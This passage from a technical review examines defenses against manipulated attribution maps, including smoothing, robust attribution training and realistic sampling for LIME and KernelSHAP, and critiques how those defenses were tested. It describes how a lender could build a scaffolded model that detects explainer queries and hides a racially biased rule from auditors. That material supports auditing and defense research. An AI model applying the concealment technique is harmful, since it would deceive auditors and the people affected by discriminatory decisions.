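For CAM, an attacker who knew about the defense recovered 58% of the distance that MeTFA had added, so the static test greatly overstated the protection. For LRP and MASK, the attacker recovered less than 10%. Gan and colleagues conclude that MeTFA weakens the attack even when the attacker knows about the defense, and their results support this for the attack they ran.

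That attack may have been much weaker than it could have been. It kept the loss term for the plain map, although an attacker who faces MeTFA gains nothing by forging a map that isn't shown to users. Where the two maps disagree, this term pulls the search away from forging the MeTFA map. The attacks also used the default settings from the original attack papers, which were not chosen for a loss with an extra term. The obvious improvements are to set $w_2$ to zero, search for new weights and learning rates, and draw new noise at every step.

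The MASK figures are weak evidence either way. Even without a defense, the attack reached only 0.1453, not far below the defended values. The comparison also omits the baseline distance between the target and the MeTFA map of the unattacked image. If that distance were 0.17, the adaptive attack on MASK would have achieved almost nothing, and if it were 0.5, the attack would have mostly succeeded.

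The attack test excluded LIME and RISE, a similar method that queries the model on randomly masked images. Gan and colleagues say that existing attacks could not target them because they provide no gradients. Some attacks don't need gradients, however, so although MeTFA's LIME and RISE maps were stable under random noise, this is not evidence of how they would perform against an adversary.

On clean images, MeTFA modestly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations. Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness by adding the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and by deleting them from the original, then subtracting the second result from the first. Over 1,000 images, MeTFA lowered this score from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE and from 0.466 to 0.433 for ScoreCAM, a variant of CAM, but raised it from 0.236 to 0.277 for IGOS, another optimization method. On noisy images, MeTFA raised the score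 for all three.

### Ordinary and robustly trained networks

In 2024 Wang and Kong attacked uniformly smoothed maps on four CIFAR-10 networks. One had ordinary training, TRADES had adversarial training meant to protect predictions, and IG-NORM and IGR had training that also aimed to keep attributions stable. Each map was smoothed over 300 noisy copies with a radius of 0.5. Wang and Kong adapted the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to limit the Euclidean size of the change, targeted the smoothed map itself, and used softplus during the search. Each cell gives the similarity after the attack, first for the plain map and then for the smoothed one.

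| Network | Saliency, top-k | Saliency, Kendall | Integrated Gradients, top-k | Integrated Gradients, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.345 → 0.385 | 0.150 → 0.167 | 0.474 → 0.530 | 0.174 → 0.382 |
| IG-NORM | 0.658 → 0.626 | 0.471 → 0.424 | 0.708 → 0.673 | 0.510 → 0.449 |
| TRADES | 0.645 → 0.608 | 0.464 → 0.412 | 0.682 → 0.653 | 0.503 → 0.453 |
| IGR | 0.835 → 0.836 | 0.755 → 0.757 | 0.840 → 0.846 | 0.784 → 0.761 |

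Smoothing helped the ordinary network on all four measures, but only the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients improved a lot. Robust training made a larger difference, and plain saliency on any of the three robustly trained networks was far more stable than smoothed saliency on the ordinary one. On two of the trained networks, IG-NORM and TRADES, smoothing made every score worse by 0.03 to 0.06. Wang and Kong call the smoothed and plain results on the trained networks comparable, which fits the third network, IGR, better than the other two.

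Part of the loss may come from the scoring. If the smoothed maps from before and after the attack use different noise, some pixels will change rank even without an attack. Yeh and colleagues, using Euclidean distance, found that smoothing reduces sensitivity. Wang and Kong attribute their disagreement with this finding to the choice of measure. If averaging halves all the scores in a map, it also halves every Euclidean change, but the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

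The radius also makes this a test of very light smoothing. In a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate of the noise has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt{d+2}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 means noise of about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 steps out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1. That is much less than the 8 steps an attack is usually allowed. Heavier noise might protect the ordinary network better while reducing faithfulness more. The table doesn't show whether it would, and it gives no support for adding smoothing to networks that already have robust training.

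### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen average over attribution methods instead of noise. They scale each map so that its scores sum to 1 and take the mean:

$$\bar E(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}E_j(x).$$

The defense averages maps from gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and LRP. It leaves the network unchanged and needs only three maps per image. It scales the maps so that none can contribute more than a third of the total, which limits the effect of manipulating any one of them.

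They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose a true map $E^*$ exists. Then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-E^*\|^2=\|\bar E-E^*\|^2+\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2,$$

so the error of the average is never larger than the typical error of its members. This holds for any set of maps, including forged ones, and that is why it says little about security. If an attacker forges all three in the same way, the last term vanishes and the average is as wrong as its members. The average can also be worse than the best single method.

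One of their tests assumed an attacker who does not know which attribution method the defender will use. Images built to fool guided backpropagation worked much less well against LRP. This test was static, and keeping the choice of method secret helps only as long as an attacker cannot manipulate several attribution maps at once.

In the harder test, the attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their proportions, and attacked the average itself. The attack followed the targeted procedure of Dombrowski and colleagues on VGG-16 with 100 images. Because maps from some methods resemble each other even without an attack, Rieger and Hansen subtracted the similarity between the original map and the target, so the table shows how much similarity the attack added. The last column covers another attack, meant to remove the score from a central square covering a quarter of the image,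 and gives the share of the square's original score that remained.

| Map under attack | Added Pearson correlation | Added top-10% overlap | Mean squared change to the image | Score left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
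| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

The average was the hardest map to forge by every measure in the table, but it was far from safe. Its correlation still rose by 0.54, and the attack on the square removed 86% of the score there. That attack must have changed all three maps. Each map originally had at least 0.34 of its total score in the square, so a single unchanged map would have contributed at least 0.11 to the average, but only 0.05 remained. This also weakens the case for a secret choice among these methods, since an attacker can target the whole set.

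Rieger and Hansen regard the small change to the image as further evidence that averaging removes vulnerabilities, but it could also mean that the search stopped early. The attack on the average changed the image half as much as the attack on saliency and about an eighth as much as the attack on guided backpropagation. An attacker allowed to make equally large changes might have forged a better map. The attack used 1,500 steps and the learning rate for saliency. LRP had needed a rate five times lower in the original experiments, so one rate may not suit an average that contains both. A more demanding test would try several learning rates, weight the three maps separately during the search and compare all methods under the same limit on image change.

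Averaging over attribution methods gives less protection against an attacker who can change the model. Rieger and Hansen exclude this case, and note that when Heo and colleagues manipulated a network's weights, the effect carried over to all the attribution methods considered. If one change to the model distorts every map in the same direction, averaging the maps does not remove the distortion.

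## Training networks to keep their attributions stable

Robust attribution training changes the prediction network itself, whereas smoothing changes only how the user computes the map. During training, the developer penalizes maps that change under small input changes, so that even an unsmoothed map should be hard to forge. Some methods compute this penalty by searching for the most damaging nearby inputs, and some by drawing nearby inputs at random. Others directly penalize the network's curvature as an estimate of how fast the map changes.

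### Penalties that use an attack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built their penalty from Integrated Gradients. Here the baseline is the original image $x$ instead of a black one, and the map $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ explains how the training loss $\ell$ changes between $x$ and an altered copy $x'$. The objective, called IG-NORM, keeps this map small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big].$$

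By completeness, the scores in $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If the penalty used this sum instead of the 1-norm, with $\lambda=1$, the objective would be exactly adversarial training for predictions. But a sum lets scores cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is 0 and the 1-norm is 10. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, uses both:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big].$$

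Chen and colleagues prove that the 1-norm and the sum lead to the same objective for one-layer networks with common losses. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also presents its training method as an extension of adversarial training for predictions.

During training, Chen and colleagues searched for $x'$ with projected gradient descent (PGD), using 40 steps on MNIST, 20 on Fashion-MNIST and 7 on traffic signs and flowers. They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on the top-scoring pixels, using 50 steps on traffic signs and 100 on the other datasets. They ran the attack three times per image and kept the worst result. In both training and testing, the budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8 out of 255 on the other two datasets. The training search enlarges $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$, whereas the test attack lowers the scores of particular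 pixels. The table gives the top-k intersection after the test attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Traffic signs | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Flowers | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training's loss has no term for the attribution map, yet it achieved 62% to 82% of IG-SUM-NORM's improvement on three of the four datasets and about a fifth on Fashion-MNIST. IG-SUM-NORM kept maps more stable than adversarial training on all four datasets. By Kendall's correlation, IG-NORM was slightly worse than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and on flowers (0.759 against 0.778), although Chen and colleagues describe their methods as consistently better.

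The training also fell well short of its goal. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, but the map penalty was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is unstable second derivatives or an unsuitable network design, and they found that deeper networks trained less stably.

A later penalty compares the directions of two ordinary Integrated Gradients maps. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) calls it IGR and adds it to a standard robust-training loss $\mathcal L$:

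$$\mathcal L+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big)\Big).$$

Gradient descent can directly optimize cosine similarity, which tends to rise and fall with Kendall's correlation. IGR reuses the altered images $\tilde x$ that PGD has already produced for the adversarial training loss $\mathcal L$. This avoids a second search, but PGD chooses those images to change the prediction, so training includes no search for the image that changes the attribution map most.

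### Penalties that need no attack

Searching for a damaging image at every training step is slow. In the NeurIPS paper *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Zifan Wang and colleagues avoid the search by penalizing curvature. Within a distance $\delta$ of the input, a gradient changes by at most about $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Smooth surface regularization (SSR) therefore minimizes

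$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)+\beta s\,\max_i\xi_i\big],$$

where the $\xi_i$ are eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian and $s$ brings the penalty to a similar scale as the loss. For a ReLU network, they use the formula

$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ contains the class probabilities. The largest eigenvalue can be computed from a matrix with one row per class, which on CIFAR-10 means 10 by 10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072.

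The formula measures only the curvature that the softmax adds within one linear piece of the network, not the kinks between pieces, where saliency jumps. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the difference between the two score gradients. A network can reduce this by shrinking $w$ or by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts $p(1-p)$ from 0.09 to about 0.001 without necessarily removing any kinks, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the saliency map is stable.

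Zifan Wang and colleagues tested SSR on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the top-pixel attack and the targeted attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. SSR trains on no attacked images, so it had not trained against either test attack. But each attack ran for only 50 steps, compared with 1,500 for the original targeted attack. Averaged over the budgets on a logarithmic scale, the top-pixel attack moved saliency maps by a cosine distance of 0.23 on an ordinary network, 0.18 after adversarial training and 0.15 after SSR. Under the targeted attack, SSR did better than adversarial training on cosine distance but worse on top-k intersection.

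Noppel describes two other penalties that need no attack. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus and penalized the Hessian, which on a softplus network does reflect the bends. Joo and colleagues' Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) compares the gradient at $x$ with the gradient at a randomly altered copy. Apart from the exact weighting, it adds

$$\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x+\delta))\big)+\lambda_2\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2,$$

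with each entry of $\delta$ drawn uniformly from $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. Random changes are a weak substitute for an attack. A network can satisfy CRC on nearly every random draw and still have a few directions in which its map changes sharply.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, avoid differentiating maps at all. Their method, ATEX, rests on a simple observation. If a prediction depends on the input only through a weighted sum, $f(x)=\sigma(\phi^\top x)$, its gradient always points along $\phi$, and moving at right angles to $\phi$ leaves the prediction unchanged. ATEX computes $\phi$ with SmoothGrad, moves a random distance along it to a point $x^i$, then moves a random distance at right angles to a point $x^p$. It trains a new network $g$ to predict at $x^p$ what the original network $f$ predicts at $x^i$:

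$$L\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p}L\big(g(x^p),f(x^i)\big).$$

The name stands for "Adversarial Training on EXplanations", but the training points are random.

Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two attacks, one that suppressed the 50 top pixels and one that highlighted a random 5-by-5-pixel square. The comparison network used softplus without ATEX. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.08, the first attack left a top-k intersection of 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 without it. On MNIST with the smallest budget, 0.02, the second attack did slightly more damage with ATEX (0.70) than without it (0.73).

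In the ATEX experiments, the sampling distances were set equal to the attack budget, so each budget has its own network. On MNIST, the top-k intersection with ATEX rose from 0.70 to 0.77 as the budget for the square attack grew from 0.02 to 0.08, meaning the attack with the larger budget did less damage. That should not happen on the same network, but here the training had changed too. These results therefore don't show how well a network trained for 0.02 would withstand an attack at 0.08. To measure that, a tester would keep one network and increase the budget.

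### What a matching test hides

Noppel identifies four papers on adversarial training for attribution maps, including the one by Chen and colleagues. All four study Integrated Gradients and measure map stability only under the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. Noppel writes that all four also used that attack for training, but Chen and colleagues specify training with PGD on their own penalty.

If a network is trained and tested against the same attack, a good score may mean that its attribution maps have become stable, or that the attack's search no longer finds the images that change them. Both lower the training penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor stable maps over masked gradients. Testing with the same attack can't distinguish the two either, because it repeats the search that the network may have learned to defeat. Adding steps helps if the search was too short. Otherwise, the tester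 needs random starts, a different objective, or altered images built on another copy of the network.

The four papers also measured robust accuracy and map stability on separate sets of attacked images, so a network could do well on both sets and still fail on an image designed to change the class and the map together. And they judged stability within a single network. In Noppel's generalized form, the penalty by Chen and colleagues compares two maps from the network being trained, so a network that produced the same map for every image would minimize it.

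*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares several training methods using the same measure, the largest eigenvalue. For each input, it searches for the direction in which the attribution changes most. It also considers accuracy, training time and design constraints. The largest eigenvalue describes the response to very small changes, so a tester would still need to run an attack at the full budget.

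### Noppel's comparison

Chapter 6 of Noppel's dissertation asks whether training needs to attack maps at all. He compared nine training methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, a small image network, and GradCAM. Three of them, PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART, protect only predictions. For each of these he built a version that also protects maps. The simplest, X-PGD-AT, minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(g(f_\theta,\tilde x),\,g(f_0,x)\big),$$

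where CE is the usual classification loss, $\tilde x$ is the attacked image and $f_0$ is the network before this training. Comparing with the original network's map prevents the constant-map solution. X-TRADES adds one term that keeps clean maps close to the originals and another that keeps clean and attacked maps close to each other. X-MART ties attacked maps to the originals, and gives the clean-to-attacked term less weight if the clean map has drifted. Noppel shows that X-PGD-AT is the same as a method by Ivankay and colleagues once their method is generalized beyond Integrated Gradients. The other three methods in the comparison were ATEX, CRC and the method by Chen and colleagues, adapted to GradCAM.

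The attacks had four goals: to change the class regardless of the map, to change the class but keep the map, to keep the class but change the map, or to change both (dual attacks). Attacks on the map either pushed it towards a bright square or moved it as far as possible from the original. Here too, the methods with a map penalty were tested on the same goal they were trained on. But the final attacks were stronger, with 500 PGD steps instead of 200, and Noppel searched for new attack settings for each of 435 trained networks. The budget was 8/255 throughout.

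Noppel had first compared three ways to attack the prediction: pushing the network away from the correct class, aiming at a random wrong class, and aiming at the most probable wrong class. He gave each 1,000 trials of settings on 2,000 test images. In dual attacks, which change both the class and the map, aiming at a random wrong class forged 98% of the maps, almost as many as aiming at the most probable one. In attacks that change the class but preserve the map, pushing the network away from the correct class left 63% accuracy, while the other two approaches left less than 1%. Noppel aimed at the most probable wrong class in all later attacks of both kinds. He based this choice on undefended networks, so another approach might work better on some of the defended ones.

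Seven people compared sample maps with the square and voted on whether each counted as forged. Noppel then set the threshold for forgery at a mean squared error of 0.084, which best reproduced their majority votes. The table shows the share of maps that the attacks forged into the square. Where it lists two accuracies, he trained separate networks for the two attacks.

| Training method | Forged, attack keeps the class | Forged, dual attack | Accuracy on clean images | Seconds per epoch |
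|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92% | |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.3% | 0.1% | 76% | 91 |
| TRADES | 0.3% | 0.0% | 80% | 96 |
| MART | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 99.9% | 0.5% | 71%, 78% | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88%, 81% | 589 |
| X-MART | 69.2% | 0.0% | 84%, 80% | 606 |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted | 98.3% | 0.0% | 87%, 82% | 612 |
| ATEX | 30.8% | 22.2% | 88% | 757 |
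| CRC | 38.4% | 31.1% | 77% | 120 |

The three methods that didn't use attribution maps during training protected the maps almost completely. This was also true when the attack didn't target the square but tried to change the map in any direction while keeping the predicted class the same. The average change was then 0.33 on ordinary networks and about 0.02 on networks trained with these three methods. The methods reduced accuracy on clean images by 12 to 17 percentage points.

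X-PGD-AT and the adapted method by Chen and colleagues failed against the attack they had trained on, probably because this attack preserves the class, so the training images never attacked the prediction. The resulting networks had 0% accuracy under a dual attack. When the same two methods used training images that attacked the prediction, they let through at most 2% of forged maps. Resistance to forged maps therefore seems to come mostly from training on prediction attacks, though Noppel considers the underlying reason unclear.

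X-TRADES doesn't fit this explanation. It was trained only on attacks that preserved the class, and it let through only 0.2% of forged maps even though a dual attack reduced its accuracy to 3%. It also kept 88% accuracy on clean images, 8 points more than TRADES. Noppel concludes that attacking maps during training currently brings "little to no benefit". X-TRADES looks like an exception for a defender who worries only about forged maps with an unchanged class, though attacks without a target map moved its maps somewhat more than those of TRADES (0.037 against 0.023).

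ATEX and CRC did better than no defense but remained vulnerable. CRC's results varied widely between networks, and it changed the maps of unattacked images three times as much as TRADES did. The ATEX result may be too pessimistic, because Noppel had to use settings published for a different network design. Both methods were also built for gradient-based maps, not GradCAM.

ATEX avoids second derivatives but was still the slowest method, because its sampling could not be split across the two graphics cards. It also ran for 200 epochs, compared with 10 for PGD adversarial training. At the measured speeds, training would take about 42 hours with ATEX, nearly 7 hours with CRC, and about 15 minutes with PGD adversarial training.

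### Target maps and goals not seen in training

A defender who trains on forged maps has to guess which map the attacker will target. Noppel trained networks on dual attacks that highlighted the left half of the image and tested them on attacks that highlighted the right half, then did the reverse. For all four methods with a map penalty, the attacks forged at most 1% of the maps, whether or not the network had trained on that target. This is less surprising given that networks trained only on prediction attacks, which have no target map, resisted forgery just as well.

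The goal of the attacks used in training mattered more. Networks trained on attacks that changed the class, including those that preserved the map, generally also resisted attacks on the map. Training on attacks that preserved the class gave little protection against a change of class and, for X-PGD-AT and the adapted method by Chen and colleagues, little protection to the map either. A developer who expects only forged maps and trains only on those could therefore end up with a network that protects neither the class nor the map.

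Bhusal and colleagues reported a different limit in March 2026. They found that adversarial training makes maps more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable when the output barely changes. The two findings are compatible if the second measure divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Suppose training halves the change in the map but reduces the change in the output to a tenth. The map then changes five times as much per unit of change in the output, even though it changes less in absolute terms. Noppel measured absolute distances between maps, so his results do not contradict this finding. Someone who expects nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical explanations may still find an adversarially trained network less consistent.

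### Re-tests on gradient-based maps

GradCAM combines the activations of a late layer, and protecting the prediction may stabilize those activations more than it stabilizes a pixel-level gradient. The results for Integrated Gradients are less favorable to plain adversarial training. In Wang and Kong's CIFAR-10 tests, IG-NORM kept unsmoothed Integrated Gradients maps only slightly more stable than TRADES did, but IGR kept them clearly more stable. Extending Noppel's conclusion to Integrated Gradients would therefore require a similar test.

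Zifan Wang and colleagues also re-tested IG-NORM when they evaluated SSR. IG-NORM's saliency maps were by far the most stable, with an average cosine distance of 0.04 under the top-pixel attack. But its training accuracy was only 49.5%, against 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training, even though they used the published code and reported the best of several attempts. The network misclassified about half of its training images, so its maps may have been stable because it had learned little. Chen and colleagues had reported much smaller accuracy losses on their own datasets, so the method may have trained badly on CIFAR-10.

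None of these re-tests shows IG-NORM or IGR clearly failing on the Integrated Gradients maps they were designed to protect. The 98.3% figure for forged maps in Noppel's comparison is for an adaptation to GradCAM, and the same adaptation held up when it was trained on images made to attack the prediction. But a 50-step attack is too weak to establish that IG-NORM or SSR is robust. Adversarial training on GradCAM has stronger support because it withstood 500-step attacks with settings chosen for each network. Those attacks all used PGD and additive changes, however, so an attack without gradients would be a useful check for gradient masking.

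A serious test of IG-NORM, IGR and SSR would attack the trained networks' own Integrated Gradients maps for at least 1,500 steps, using softplus activations during the search, several random starts, and both targeted and untargeted objectives. It would also include an adversarially trained network with the same accuracy on clean images, so that the effects of a weak classifier or of more robust predictions aren't attributed to the map penalty.

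## Realistic sampling for LIME and KernelSHAP

Smoothing and robust training make it harder to forge the attribution map of a model built in good faith. An auditor who runs LIME or KernelSHAP on a lender's model has a different problem, because the lender may have built the model to mislead the auditor. A scaffolded model processes the explainer's artificial inputs differently from real applications.

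### How a scaffolded model hides its rule

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such models in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of real data.
2. Generate the queries that LIME or KernelSHAP would send about those rows.
3. Train a detector, here a random forest of 100 decision trees, to tell the queries from the real rows.
4. Release a model that applies a biased rule $b$ to inputs the detector accepts as real, and an innocuous rule $u$ to inputs it flags.

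$$e(x)=\begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if the detector accepts } x\\ u(x) & \text{if the detector flags } x\end{cases}$$

The detector can easily tell sampled inputs from real data because many of the samples are unrealistic. LIME, as they ran it, adds independent noise to every feature. KernelSHAP keeps some of the applicant's features and takes the rest from another row, so it can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

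In the tests, $b$ used only the sensitive feature. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, it predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The innocuous rule used one or two synthetic features unrelated to race, or, on German Credit, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in explanations of held-out rows.

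| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | KernelSHAP, one innocuous feature | KernelSHAP, two innocuous features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | |

The sensitive feature still sometimes ranked second or third, though under LIME it did so only about as often as features that neither rule used. In one LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the unrelated feature's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42. KernelSHAP was more resistant to attacks that used two innocuous features because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. When no single feature determines the prediction, KernelSHAP spreads the credit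 over several.

The attack on KernelSHAP also made the scaffolded model apply its biased rule to fewer real rows. Against LIME, the model agreed with the biased rule on every held-out row, but against KernelSHAP it agreed on only 91% of rows for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. If the synthetic feature is a coin flip, the innocuous rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance. The 25% disagreement on Communities and Crime then means that the detector flagged about half of the real communities as synthetic, so the model hid its bias partly by applying the innocuous rule to them.

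Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rows that are really queries with the share of queries that the detector flags. LIME became very vulnerable once F1 passed 0.8. KernelSHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. F1 is a poor guide to how much the detector's errors hurt the attacker, since a detector that flags every row of a balanced test set scores 0.67.

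A scaffold whose detector was trained on LIME's queries did not fool KernelSHAP. Almost any new sampler will likewise look strong against a detector trained on the old one, so an adaptive test has to retrain the detector on the new sampler's queries.

### LIME with a learned generator

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua et al., 2021) replaces LIME's random noise with rows from a generative adversarial network for tabular data. The network's generator produces rows, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. When LIME explains the prediction for a particular applicant, the generator produces rows conditioned on that applicant's categories. An optional filter then drops rows that the discriminator scores as unrealistic.

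They ran the attack twice, first with a detector trained on LIME's ordinary queries and then with one trained on the new generator's output. The table gives the share of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first, so a higher number means a better defense.

| Explainer | Detector | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% |
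| Generator | Old | 99.7% | 61.2% | 2.2% |
| Generator and filter | Old | 99.9% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| Generator | Retrained | 82.7% | 16.8% | 0.6% |
| Generator and filter | Retrained | 84.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% |

The 99.94% in the abstract comes from the static test. Against the retrained detector, the defense still works well on COMPAS, loses more than half of its benefit on German Credit, and has little effect on first-place rankings on Communities and Crime.

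The filtered version does better when ranks below first are also counted. On Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, it put the sensitive feature in the top ten in 83% of explanations, compared with 11% without the filter and 10% expected from a random ranking. However, the filter may not have been tested against a fully informed attacker. Saito and colleagues gave the attacker the generator, but they don't state whether the attacker's training rows had also passed the filter. If they hadn't, the detector learned to recognize rows that the explainer then discarded.

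Saito and colleagues conclude that their method remains more accurate than LIME even against the stronger attacker. This holds on all three datasets for ranking the sensitive feature first, but not on Communities and Crime for placing it in the top 30. There, the generator without the filter placed the feature in the top 30 25% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary LIME and 30% expected by chance.

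### Generating whole rows or mixing them

In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tried a similar form of focused sampling with three generators. One is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a row and reconstructs slightly different versions of it. Another samples from bell-shaped clusters fitted to the data. The third, TreeEnsemble, fills in feature values as it moves down random decision trees, so that later values fit the earlier ones.

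The attacker also trained the detector on data from these generators. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested all but a few unsupported pairings of explainer and attack generators, including the adaptive case where the two match. The cluster-based generator and TreeEnsemble each made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. LIME was less robust with the autoencoder than with its ordinary noise, probably because of badly chosen settings.

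KernelSHAP gained less than LIME. LIME uses complete rows from the generator, but KernelSHAP still takes some features from the applicant and the rest from a generated row. If the applicant is 19 with one year of employment and the generated row describes a 55-year-old with thirty, the combination can be a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, which is impossible. Drawing the generated row from near the applicant reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

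A third method, IME, resisted the attack even with its original sampling. IME estimates Shapley values by averaging differences between pairs of predictions instead of fitting a regression. The reason for its resistance is unclear, since it also mixes values from different rows. It is slower than LIME and KernelSHAP, but in preliminary tests TreeEnsemble reduced the number of samples IME needed by 30% to 50%.

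On COMPAS, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested more cautious attackers, whose models apply the biased rule only when the detector is especially sure an input is real. This lowered the share of explanations that exposed race, but enough still did to warn an auditor. In general, a few exposures might be enough. If 6% of explanations on Communities and Crime put the sensitive feature first, an auditor who checks 100 communities should expect about six such cases, compared with one if 100 features were ranked at random. The auditor would still need to know how often a fair model produces the same result.

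All these generators need real data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. This is sensible, but an operator who supplies the data can choose a misleading sample.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep KernelSHAP's mixed rows but give more weight to background rows that resemble the applicant. For a set $S$ of known features, they replace the plain average over $L$ background rows $x_i$ with

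$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} d_i\,f(x_S,\,x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} d_i},\qquad d_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},x_{i,\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\bar S$ contains the unknown features, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighborhood. LIME's own weights don't achieve this. As Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out, LIME's usual version for tables weights a query by how many features it changes, and ignores how far it changes them. Around the input $(1,1,1)$, the query $(1,1,10000)$ gets more weight than $(1,2,2)$.

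A random forest detector and a boosted-tree detector both became worse at recognizing the mixed rows as $\sigma$ shrank. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues then repeated the scaffolding attack on COMPAS for ten randomly chosen people with $\sigma=0.5$. The innocuous feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than with KernelSHAP. But they don't clearly state whether the attacker's detector was retrained on the local rows, so the result can't count as an adaptive test. Ten people is also a small sample.

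The weighting also creates a loophole that an attacker can exploit without a detector. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, so does every attribution. If everyone with appreciable weight shares the applicant's race, substituting the applicant's race for theirs changes nothing, and a model that uses only race gets a score of zero for race. A narrow neighborhood makes the queries realistic partly by excluding the comparisons between races that the auditor cares about. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of $\sigma$, which would at least show the score for race falling toward zero as $\sigma$ shrinks.

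### SHLIME

Other defenses keep the original queries and either apply anomaly detection to the model's answers or combine several explanations. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine explanations by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They first replicated the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then tested the combined method against attacks whose detectors varied in quality. The method ranked features correctly more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, after which its accuracy declined gradually.

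The detectors had learned to recognize LIME's queries or SHAP's. Chauhan and colleagues built none for SHLIME itself, which they acknowledge limits their results, so the test was static. An obvious adaptive attack would be to train one detector on both kinds of query.

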